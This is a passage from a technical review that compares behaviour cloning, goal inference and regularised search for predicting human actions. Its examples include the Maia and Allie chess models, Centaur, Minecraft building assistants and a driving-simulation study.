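| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.86 | 39.83 | 44.61 | 40.43 |
| Leela, best version on average | 40.46 | 44.45 | 48.69 | 44.53 |
| Maia trained on 1100s | 51.48 | 49.13 | 45.85 | 48.82 |
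| Maia trained on 1500s | 50.79 | 52.61 | 50.76 | 51.39 |
| Maia trained on 1900s | 48.51 | 52.26 | 53.20 | 51.32 |
| Maia-2 | 51.72 | 54.15 | 53.87 | 53.25 |

Maia-2's reported gain over Maia of almost two percentage points is measured against the best single Maia network. Someone who knows the player's rating would instead pick the right Maia network for each group. Doing so with the three networks in the table gives an average accuracy of 52.43%, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points. Maia-2, which uses one network for all ratings, has a clearer advantage on two other measures. Its probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the nine separate Maia networks. On a further test set, its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 4.1 equally likely moves, compared with 4.7 for the best Maia network.

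No model will get close to 100%. Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

### What the position leaves out

The earlier moves in a chess game seem to help predict a person's next move. Maia-2 ignores them because a perfect player needs only the current position, plus a few details such as whether castling is still allowed, and Tang and colleagues judged the effect of leaving them out to be small. However, the original Maia had gained about three percentage points from seeing recent moves, and the later *Otter* (2026) reports 47.61% for a version that sees only the position and 55.23% for the full model, which also uses the game's history.

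In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) restored the history in Maia-3, a network that sees the current position and the seven before it. Accuracy rose substantially as they added positions up to the seventh, then levelled off. They tested several models on 884,049 positions from blitz games, which give each player a few minutes for the whole game. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the nearest-rated Maia network. Maia-3's gains over earlier models grew with the players' ratings. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, under a quarter of Maia-2's size, still reached 55.4%. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model that could also see the earlier moves, scored 53.7%. The missing history doesn't explain all of Maia-2's deficit, because Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in this test.

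Earlier moves help predict a player's next move, so a model that assumes the person responds only to the current position loses information. This supports cloning in one respect, but it isn't evidence against inferring goals. Earlier moves may help because they reveal what the player is planning, which is one explanation Monroe and colleagues offer.

People also play differently when they are running out of time, but the Maia models don't take the clock as an input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, added the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves to the Maia-3 design. They trained on 1.8 billion positions and tested on games from May 2026. When they matched the Maia-3 tests by keeping only blitz games and dropping the opening moves and time scrambles, their model predicted 57.88% of moves and Maia-3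 predicted 57.46%. On all 1.49 million test positions, the scores were 56.79% and 55.45%, but this set includes very fast games and time scrambles that Maia-3 was not trained on.

For a fairer test of the clock's value, Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller models for the same number of steps on the same data, one with the clock and one without. Including the clock raised accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. The improvement was 0.61 points for players rated 1200 to 1500 and 0.91 for those rated 2100 to 2500. With under 5% of the time left, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. The model without the clock had learned one average policy for calm and hurried play, so it played too well when people were in a rush.

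Another approach uses inputs further removed from the raw position. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) wrote small programs to track progress in textbook opening strategies, such as controlling the centre, and trained a standard classifier on the results. They claim a 25% improvement over Maia, but they studied openings, whereas Maia's own tests leave out the first moves. Their method still predicts actions from past actions, so it shows that cloning can use expert knowledge about people, though an expert has to write that knowledge down.

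### From typical players to particular people

Each of these models predicts a typical player of a given rating. Predicting one particular person can take more data than most people ever produce. *Matilda* (2026) summarises earlier attempts to continue Maia's training on a single player's games. This raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points but took at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the original Maia often did better. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average gain of only 0.5% from doing the same with Maia-2. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which also builds on Maia-2 but starts with a description of the new player borrowed from similar players it has already modelled, so it needs only about 20 of the new player's games.

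Maia4All needs fewer games because it has learned how players differ. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to learn such differences from scratch and use them to make the kind of predictions that usually come from inferring goals. They objected to methods in which an engineer assumes beforehand that people are noisy planners. Their network, ToMnet, has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that represents the agent's character. The second similarly summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, to represent its present state of mind. The third uses both summaries and the current situation to predict what the agent will do. All three learn together from the errors in the final prediction, so nobody specifies what the summaries should contain.

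In the simplest experiment, agents on an 11 × 11 grid ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions (four directions and staying put) with fixed personal probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had a favourite action that it almost always took. In another, most agents spread their choices widely. Suppose a new agent moves left once. Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will move left next time if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. ToMnet learned to make predictions close to these just by training on a thousand agents from a population. After training on a mixture of populations, it could also adjust its predictions to the kind of agent it was observing.

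Other agents planned their way to objects they wanted. ToMnet learned to infer a new agent's preferred object from a few past episodes, a task normally done with inverse reinforcement learning. It also learned to predict agents that could see only part of the grid and so acted on outdated beliefs, like the walker who hasn't heard that the bridge is closed. Nobody had programmed beliefs or a planner into the network.

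These agents were all computer programs in tiny worlds, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could generate as many episodes as they liked. The experiments show that a learned predictor can pick up on goals and false beliefs when the training data contain enough examples of both. Recorded human behaviour may not contain enough, because few datasets show the same person pursuing known goals in many different places and also record what they could see each time.

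### A language model trained on psychology experiments

In *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues attempted to clone behaviour across many tasks at once, rather than in a single game like chess. They collected Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language, with more than 10 million choices from over 60,000 participants. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on these records. Given the instructions and what has happened so far, the model predicts the participant's next choice.

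Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists design for particular tasks. Binz and colleagues also report that it carried over to experiments with a new cover story, experiments with a changed structure, and entirely new domains. New domains are a harder test than new participants. People in a familiar experiment tend to do what earlier participants did, so a model can predict many of their choices by learning the experiment's usual results, which help less in a new domain.

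*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that nobody can interpret such scores without first examining the training data closely. It also disputes that a model shares the mechanisms behind people's choices just because it imitates those choices. Predicting which button a participant will press doesn't require settling that second point. The first matters more for prediction, because a good score on a "new" task that closely resembles a training task is little evidence of how the model will handle a task unlike any in the training set.

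### When errors build up

In most of the chess results, the model predicts one move at a time. After each move, the tester gives it the real position, so an earlier mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. A car predicting where a pedestrian will be in ten seconds can't be given the pedestrian's real position at each step. It has to simulate the pedestrian, using each predicted step as the start of the next. One wrong turn can take the simulated pedestrian somewhere real ones rarely go, where the model has little data and is more likely to go wrong again.

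Suppose a cloned policy errs on 1% of steps in familiar places. At best, it recovers from each error immediately and makes 0.01 × T errors on average over T steps. At worst, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later step is wrong too. Step t is then correct only if the policy has made no errors through step t, which has probability 0.99^t. Summing the chance of error, 1 − 0.99^t, over all T steps gives the average number of errors in the last column.

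| Steps | Expected errors with immediate recovery | Expected errors with no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

Doubling the walk from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the errors in the worst case by almost four. For an error rate ε and a walk of T steps, the worst-case total is about εT²/2 when εT is small, so it grows with the square of the walk's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that growth of this order can occur in a world with only three situations. One remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. This can work for a robot with a patient teacher, but a car that has to predict what pedestrians will do can't stop to question them.

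Foster and colleagues answer that the error rate need not stay fixed as walks get longer. If one policy governs every step, a recorded walk of 100 turns contains ten times as many examples of it as a walk of 10 turns. Their analysis treats the whole walk as a single observation. Training on log-likelihood then amounts to estimating how probable each complete walk is, and they measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance. This takes the square root of each walk's true and predicted probabilities, squares the difference and adds up over all walks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

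D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded walks and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps doesn't appear.

The case for learning behaviour directly still has to account for what happens after the simulation takes a wrong turn. Suppose the person always does the same thing in the same situation. The simulation and the person then pass through the same places until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same along the person's walk as along the simulated walk, so the recorded walks are enough to estimate it. The simulation loses nothing if they never disagree, and at most R, the largest total reward available, if they do. Foster and colleagues conclude that the expected loss of reward is at most 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

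With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded walks and δ = 5%, the bound is 8.5% of R. If each step is worth up to one point, that is 0.85 points over 10 steps and 8.5 over 100, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task did not increase the imitator's loss as a share of the total reward. The experts in these experiments were trained programs, and none of the data came from people.

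The result holds under three conditions. First, the person's true policy has to be among the candidates. It isn't if, for example, walkers choose by how tired they are and the network sees neither tiredness nor anything that reveals it. Second, the policy has to share its parameters across steps. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, a longer walk doesn't provide more examples of each rule, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. Third, the expert has to be consistent, and people are not. For an expert who chooses partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result in which halving the loss can take four times as many walks instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number of walks needed to keep the loss steady also grows with the square of the length.

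That last condition matters less for prediction than for control, because the weaker result concerns lost reward, and predictions aren't judged by reward. The bound on D² holds for inconsistent people too. By a standard inequality, any probability the simulation produces, such as the chance that the pedestrian will be on the crossing at step 50, is off by at most the square root of D². In the example, that is at most 14 percentage points with 1,000 walks and 4.5 with 10,000, however long the walk. A real neural network has far more than 1,000 possible settings, so the way the error scales is more useful than these figures. The guarantee also assumes that the person is walking in the same town as in the recordings.

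### Copying the wrong cue

Foster and colleagues accept that cloned policies are probably unstable in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why. One suspected reason is causal confusion, in which a model predicts an action from something that accompanies it instead of from what causes it.

A model of a driver might receive a record every tenth of a second, including whether the brakes are already on. Suppose the driver brakes twice over 1,000 records, for a few seconds each time. A model that repeats the driver's last action will be wrong only four times, at the start and end of each braking, so it scores 99.6% despite having learned nothing about pedestrians or red lights. Used one step ahead, it misses both moments when the driver starts to brake, which are the most important ones for another car to predict, and used as a simulation, it never brakes.

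A predictor can usefully rely on a correlate of behaviour, even one that doesn't cause it. If walkers with umbrellas tend to take the covered street, an umbrella is a good clue to their route, even though handing someone an umbrella on a dry day would not change it. The umbrella becomes a bad clue when the correlation no longer holds, for example when a shop starts giving umbrellas away.

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a particular cue by changing that input and holding the rest fixed, which reveals more than high accuracy alone. Dziwniel and Lu did this with their chess model. Players who are short of time also tend to be in certain kinds of position, so the model might have learned to blunder on those boards without using the clock. They kept the boards from real time scrambles and told the model that the players had plenty of time. Its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%,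 which shows that the model uses the timing information. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have blundered that much less with more time. Testing that would require giving players the same positions and more time.

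## The case for using both: planning as one tool of a learned predictor

Christiano proposed training AI agents to take whichever action their human overseer would most approve of, rather than to pursue the outcomes people want. Many researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than policies. In *Learn policies or goals?* he replied that the two approaches complement each other. An agent trained to earn approval can infer goals as one of its methods and drop it where it fails.

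One objection was that a goal and a world model are often the shortest description of a good policy. In reply, Christiano asks the reader to imagine having to earn an alien overseer's approval. You could watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what they value, and help them get it. You might not start with this strategy, and you might later find a better one, but in the long run you should earn about as much approval as someone who always used it. If the aliens give you a good inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, you don't need to invent one.

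Critics also pointed out that data about goals is plentiful, while data about approval takes a lot of work to collect because someone has to judge individual decisions. Christiano answers that the agent needs only enough judgements to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes they want. The agent can work out those outcomes from ordinary observations of people in many settings.

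The remaining objection is that an agent trained on approval can never decide better than its overseer can judge. Christiano suggests that the overseer judge each action with the help of another approval-trained agent, so that together they are smart enough to evaluate it. The alternative is to use inverse reinforcement learning to separate the good parts of human decisions from the bad, which he finds appealing but unproven.

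Even if inferring goals is a good method, Christiano argues against building it in and leaving approval out, because an inferred goal is only an approximation. An agent built to pursue that goal will keep pursuing it where the approximation is bad, whereas an approval-trained agent treats the goal as "a means to an end" and can depart from it when the agent predicts that people would object.

### From approval to behaviour

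A person may not do what they would approve of. The walker who hasn't heard that Mill Street has reopened would probably approve of a suggestion to take it, but will still take Park Street.

The reply about simplicity applies here almost unchanged. A program scored on cross-entropy can use inverse planning wherever that improves its score, and depart from the plan wherever people do. The objection about data is much weaker here, because every recorded action is a training example and nobody has to judge it. The objection about exceeding human judgement doesn't apply, because a predictor that outputs better choices than the person makes is predicting wrongly.

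The alien example shows that a good strategy exists, but training may not find it. Finding it may take more data than anyone has. A neural network trained on a few thousand walks may learn only rules of thumb for familiar junctions, and nothing that works like a route-finder. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet did learn to predict goal-seeking agents without a built-in planner, but its designers could generate as many episodes as they wanted. With less data, an engineer can supply a ready-made planner, as the helpful aliens did. The question is then how much the program should rely on it.

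### Weighting two predictors by their record

A Bayesian mixture is the simplest way to set that reliance. The program runs a cloned policy and a goal-based planner side by side and averages their predictions, giving each a weight. After every move it multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to what the person did, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the planner has weight w and gave the move probability p, and the policy gave it q, then

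new weight of the planner = w·p / (w·p + (1 − w)·q)

Suppose the planner and the policy start with equal weight. On each of three moves, the planner assigns a probability of 0.8 to what the person does, and the policy assigns 0.5. The person then makes a slip, to which the planner had assigned 0.05 and the policy 0.4.

| Move | Planner | Policy | Mixture | Planner's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
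| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 (slip) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

One slip undoes more than three good predictions had built up, because the planner had treated it as nearly impossible.

Whatever the person does, the mixture's total log loss is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, above the better model's. The mixture gives the whole record the average of the two models' probabilities, which is at least half the better model's probability, and halving a probability adds ln 2 to the log loss. In the example, the total loss over the four moves is 3.00 for the policy, 3.67 for the planner and 3.28 for the mixture. Over 1,000 moves, the extra loss is less than 0.001 a move.

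By the same reasoning, the mixture can't beat the better model over the whole record, because an average is never larger than the larger of two numbers. It protects against choosing the wrong model, but it can be slow to shift weight from one model to the other. Suppose the policy does better by 0.1 per move on ordinary streets. After 100 moves, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to one. If the walker then reaches roadworks, where the planner gives each turn a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.1, the planner needs five turns to regain the larger weight.

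An engineer can reduce the delay by keeping separate weights for junctions near roadworks, which adds at most another ln 2 to the total loss. The engineer can go further and train a network to set the weights based on the situation. That comes closer to Christiano's agent, which is supposed to predict where the inferred goal will fail before acting on it.

### Search that stays close to the cloned policy

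To do better than both models, a program has to combine them within a single move. KL-regularised search does this by looking for the policy π that earns a high action value without departing too far from a policy τ cloned from people:

maximise Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected action value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the cloned policy, multiplied by a number λ that sets the price of departing from it. The solution is

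π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. The cloned policy therefore replaces the Boltzmann rule's assumption that people would choose uniformly at random if they didn't care about the outcome.

Suppose people choose among three chess moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a search gives those moves Q values of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the rarest move scores highest.

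| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy τ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Action value Q | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Combined policy at λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Combined policy at λ = 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

A large λ leaves the cloned policy almost unchanged, and a λ close to zero puts almost all the probability on the best move. Between these extremes, a move that hardly anyone considers stays unlikely even if it is the best. If the clone had given C only 0.1% and B 39.9%, C would get 1.5% at λ = 0.25. This is a reasonable model of a player who calculates well but only among the moves they notice.

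The formula can also count the same thing twice. At the junction from the previous section, 70% of walkers turn left although it takes two minutes longer. That 70% already reflects how much they care about the delay. With a score of minus one point per minute and λ = 2, the formula subtracts for the delay again and lowers the prediction to 46%, which is worse than using the clone's prediction unchanged. But if roadworks add another ten minutes to the left-hand street, the same formula lowers the prediction to under 1% without any new records. So search should help when the clone's prediction doesn't reflect a consequence that people take into account, and hurt when the prediction was already right.

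In chess, no program can calculate Q exactly, because there are too many continuations. Monte Carlo tree search estimates it from a limited number of trial continuations, called playouts. At each position in a playout, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, and N(a) is the number that tried move a. The second term favours moves that people often play and shrinks each time the program tries them, so later playouts go increasingly to moves that have turned out well. When a playout reaches a new position, a neural network estimates who will win from there, and the program updates the average Q of every move along the path. At the end, the program uses each move's share of the playouts as its probability.

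Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that these shares approximately solve the same kind of problem as KL-regularised search, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction, from τ to π. The parameter c has the same role as λ. For the three chess moves, this version gives 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24 at λ = 1, and about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71 at λ = 0.25. The numbers differ somewhat, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the exact form mattered less than doing some reasonable regularised search.

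### Small gains in predicting moves

The search that lowered Maia's accuracy used settings from an engine built to win, and Jacob and colleagues looked for better ones. They gave three Maia networks 50 playouts per move and tried several values of c. They did the same in Go with a network they trained on about 73,000 professional games. In the table, the search stays closest to the clone at c = 10 and moves furthest from it at c = 0.5.

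| Moves predicted correctly (%) | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

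Every row rises and then falls. For the weakest players, the best setting gains 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero given a standard error of about 0.1 on each figure. For players rated 1900, the gain is 1.1 points and the best c is smaller, so the search can move further from the clone before it does harm. Their gain also tended to be larger in slower games, from 0.8 points with three minutes per player to around 2 points in the longest games. Both patterns fit the idea that stronger players, and players with more time, calculate more.

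Search improved the probabilities as well as the top choice. Cross-entropy fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go. Jacob and colleagues computed the probabilities after search by solving the smooth version of the problem with the search's Q values. They couldn't use the shares of playouts directly because, with only 50 playouts, some moves that people played got none, and giving zero probability to a move that was played makes the loss infinite.

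The same search made the programs much stronger. At c = 2, where its predictions were best, Maia1900 with search scored 88% against Maia1900 alone.

Jacob and colleagues then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give orders to armies and fleets and all move at once. They used the version without negotiation. Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move simultaneously, because the value of an order depends on what the others are ordering. Their method takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a cloned policy. It then repeatedly shifts each player's policy towards actions that do well against the others' current policies, while penalising departures from the clone.

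With λ = 0.1, this search predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than search with no penalty. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning, without this penalty, matched people's orders only 29.1% and 37.8% of the time. So in Diplomacy, using the clone kept the search's orders closer to people's, but adding search did not clearly improve on the clone's predictions.

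### Matching a player's strength

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Its network was trained on 91 million fast games from Lichess to predict the next move, how long the player will think about it and who will win. Allie sets its number of playouts in proportion to the predicted thinking time, which correlated with people's actual times at 0.70. The value estimates that guide the search also come only from human games, not from a chess engine.

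Search raised Allie's accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, and the advantage appeared only at ratings of about 2300 and above. Zhang and colleagues also had versions of Allie and Maia play thousands of games on Lichess against people of different ratings. A program that imitates players well should play at its opponent's level and win about half its games. The researchers estimated each version's strength against opponents in each 200-point rating band and compared it with those opponents' average rating.

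| Program | Accuracy (%) | Average error in strength | Largest error | Strength shown against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-rated Maia | 51.6 | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 55.7 | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 playouts every move | 55.9 | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, playouts set by thinking time | 55.9 | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

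Without search, Allie played more than 350 points too weakly against the strongest opponents. Search with a variable number of playouts removed nearly all of that error. It made Allie play slightly too strongly against beginners, where Allie without search had been closer to the right level.

The last two rows have the same accuracy but are 210 points apart in strength against 2500-rated players. One blunder in 40 moves can decide a chess game, but changing one move in 40 barely affects average accuracy. Fixing those few moves matters a lot to someone who wants a realistic opponent.

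A better clone has helped more than search in predicting an ordinary player's next move. On the same test positions, Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves correctly without search, using fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. It beat Allie without search by 1.4 percentage points, seven times the gain from adding search to Allie. A stronger clone may therefore be able to learn from the records part of what search supplied.

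### Search as evidence for a learned model

For the highest-rated players, search still adds a lot to Maia-3. *Matilda*, a 2026 preprint, uses Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves Maia-3 rates most likely. A small network uses Maia-3's scores and Stockfish's evaluations to learn how far to adjust each move's probability. The adjustments start at zero, so the system begins identical to Maia-3 and departs from it only as far as training on human games supports.

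This is close to what Christiano described. Allie uses the search result as its move, while Matilda uses it as one more input, and training on human moves sets how much that input counts. The search can be much stronger than the players, because the network can learn to ignore good moves that people don't find.

On fast games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% and cross-entropy fell by 18.5%. With slower games included, cross-entropy fell by 21.9% for players above 3000, 12% for those between 2900 and 3000, 4.3% for those between 2800 and 2900, and around half a percent for those below 2800.

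Search may still be useful for players rated 2500 to 2800, despite that sudden drop. Stockfish evaluated every test position only for players above 2800. For those between 2500 and 2800, it covered only the slower games, which make up about 6% of the data, so the network had no search results for most of their moves. Jacob and colleagues found a gain from search at a rating of 1900, with a weaker clone.

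*Matilda* compares versions trained on the same data, with and without Stockfish's evaluations, to check where the improvement came from. The gain at ratings above 2800 came from the evaluations. It was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, as one would expect of players who calculate.

Another possible explanation is that some of these players were secretly using an engine. Before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the data above 3000 came from declared computer accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. The preprint excludes these accounts, and predictions improved for 91% of the 105 players left in that band. A few undetected cheaters could inflate the average gain, but they could not easily explain an improvement across so many players.

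### Building houses in Minecraft

Board games have exact rules and an obvious goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a looser task, in which people build a house in Minecraft from a blueprint shown to them on the screen. The task has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are allowed at any moment. Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions, working alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half.

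Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the builders. Two were reward-based models, which learned to place correct blocks and avoid incorrect ones by practising, without any human data. One of these was trained with PPO and included some randomness to approximate the Boltzmann rule. The other used AlphaZero, the method behind the strongest self-taught game programs. Three were clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three each added KL-regularised tree search to one of the clones. The table shows both reward-based models, the best clone and the best clone with tree search. The cross-entropy figures are for people building alone.

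| Model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | n/a | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models failed because they built too fast and in ways people don't. They had the blueprint, so the failure didn't come from building toward the wrong house. The PPO model predicted people's actions worse than a uniform guess over all 20,000 actions, which would give a cross-entropy of 9.9.

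The clone predicted people's next actions best, assigning them a geometric mean probability of 15%, against 14% for the clone with search. But the clone was far too slow when it had to build a house by itself, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to small errors that accumulate. Adding search helped it get back to useful work, and with search it built at close to human pace.

This match is partly a result of tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three strengths of search and chose the middle one partly because it built at about the same pace as people. The strongest built faster than people at first, and the weakest built too slowly. The middle setting alone reproduced the human pace fairly well at all four times, which is some evidence that the model is realistic. However, none of the three settings predicted the next action better than the clone, and with only five builders the results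 may not hold for other people.

### Two different tests

A model can predict a person's next action well but fail to reproduce their whole performance, as the Minecraft clone does. The reverse is also possible. A chess program that alternates brilliant moves with absurd ones could win exactly as often as a 1500-rated player and still predict that player's moves badly.

How a program picks moves from its predictions also affects how well it plays. Suppose 60% of players find the sound move in a position and the other 40% make a variety of mistakes. A program that always plays the most likely move will always find the sound one there. Jacob and colleagues say this is why the weakest Maia networks seem to beat the players they imitate when the networks nearly always play their top choice. The strongest Maia, even when it plays this way, is weaker than 1900-rated players in all but the fastest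 games, and search helps correct this.

A self-driving car deciding whether to brake in the next second needs a good prediction of the pedestrian's next step. The evidence so far favours a clone for that, with search added for people who calculate a lot. A town planner simulating an hour of foot traffic, or a developer training an assistant with a simulated person, needs behaviour that is realistic from start to finish. In Minecraft, the assistants that worked best across all eight simulated builders had trained with clones that search, and the worst had trained with the reward-based models.

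### Using clones to infer goals

The two methods can also be combined the other way round, by using cloned policies in place of the planner in inverse planning. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal. As a new person acts, it checks which policy best matches their actions so far.

They illustrate this with a person who leaves home either for a grocery store to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Going north first or east first takes the same time to the store, but this person nearly always goes north, through a park. One day the person sets off east. A planner that considers only travel time gives an eastward start a probability of 0.5 for either destination, so seeing it doesn't change the planner's estimate of where the person is going. Suppose a policy cloned from the person's earlier trips to the store gives an eastward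 start a probability of only 0.1, while the policy for work gives it 0.5. If both destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of work is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 by Bayes' rule.

Elhadad and colleagues tested this on a small grid with simulated walkers. They measured success by the F1-score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 when every guess is right. When the walkers had a habitual route of this sort, all the imitation methods scored 1 after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. A comparison program that learned Q for each goal and assumed walkers follow it scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

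With six possible goals, 30% of the path visible and walkers who kept making needless turns, behaviour cloning scored 0.84 and the comparison program 0.57. When the walkers took exact shortest paths, the comparison program scored 0.87 and behaviour cloning 0.79. Assuming that people plan well therefore improves predictions when the assumption is true.

One of the successful imitation methods learns a reward function along with each policy, so the advantage over the comparison program came from learning how these walkers behave. A planner with a learned preference for parks might have done as well. Elhadad and colleagues also programmed the walkers' habits and errors themselves, and they scored only the guess about the goal, not predictions of the next action.

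GRAIL lacks one of the main advantages of planning because it needs recorded trips to every destination on its list. If a new café opens, GRAIL can't recognise that someone is going there until a few walks to the café have been recorded, whereas a route-finder needs only the address.

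## What happens in new situations and with little data

Supporters of goal-based models say these models need less data and carry over better to new situations, while supporters of cloning say learned policies predict better once there is plenty of data. Both claims can be true. At the junction where 70% of walkers turn left out of habit, a clone starts to predict better than the best-fitting planner after about seven observations. But at a junction missing from the records, the clone can only rely on how people behave at junctions that look similar.

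We still need to test how much data a clone needs before it catches up, and whether more data helps if it all comes from the wrong situations.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) tested both in a driving simulation (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who then makes room. It can also wait for the driver to pass, but that takes longer. To choose well, the robot has to predict how the driver will respond to its move.

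The "human" was a program that planned five steps ahead. It earned points for moving forward and lost them for getting close to the robot, straying towards the edge of a lane, leaving the road, or steering and accelerating too hard. It also received the robot's plan in advance, which no real driver would.

The goal-based model used the same features and planning method as the simulated driver, so it only had to learn the feature weights through inverse reinforcement learning. The other model was a neural network that learned to predict the driver's response directly from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. With either model, the robot looked for the plan that would earn it the most reward, given the driver's predicted response. Both models started with some training on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

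The robot with the goal-based model merged in front of the driver even before it had any data on how the two cars interact. The two models made similar predictions at this stage but differed on how the driver would respond if the robot changed its plan. In the goal-based model, a robot cutting in makes a collision likely, so the driver's best plan is to slow down. The network was trained on recordings in which no other car affected the driver, so it predicted nearly the same driving whatever the robot planned. Given those predictions, the robot's best option was to let the driver pass.

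Swamy and colleagues then trained both models on recordings of the robot driving at constant speed near the human. This improved the goal-based model but not the network, because the human reacts only mildly to a car travelling steadily nearby, and merging requires predicting a much stronger reaction.

The usual remedy is to let the robot drive with its current model, record what happens and retrain, but this also failed. The model predicted that drivers would pass, so the robot never tried merging in front of them, and the new recordings contained no examples of a driver making room. Collecting more data this way would only have reinforced that prediction.

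The network improved only when Swamy and colleagues mixed in recordings of a robot that already had the correct model of the driver and so merged in the best way. They call this idealised exploration because a real robot has no access to the correct model. The network then matched the goal-based model's performance, but needed about ten times as much data. A third method, which learned the robot's actions by trial and error without predicting the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse. In practice, recordings of people merging in front of each other might supply the missing examples.

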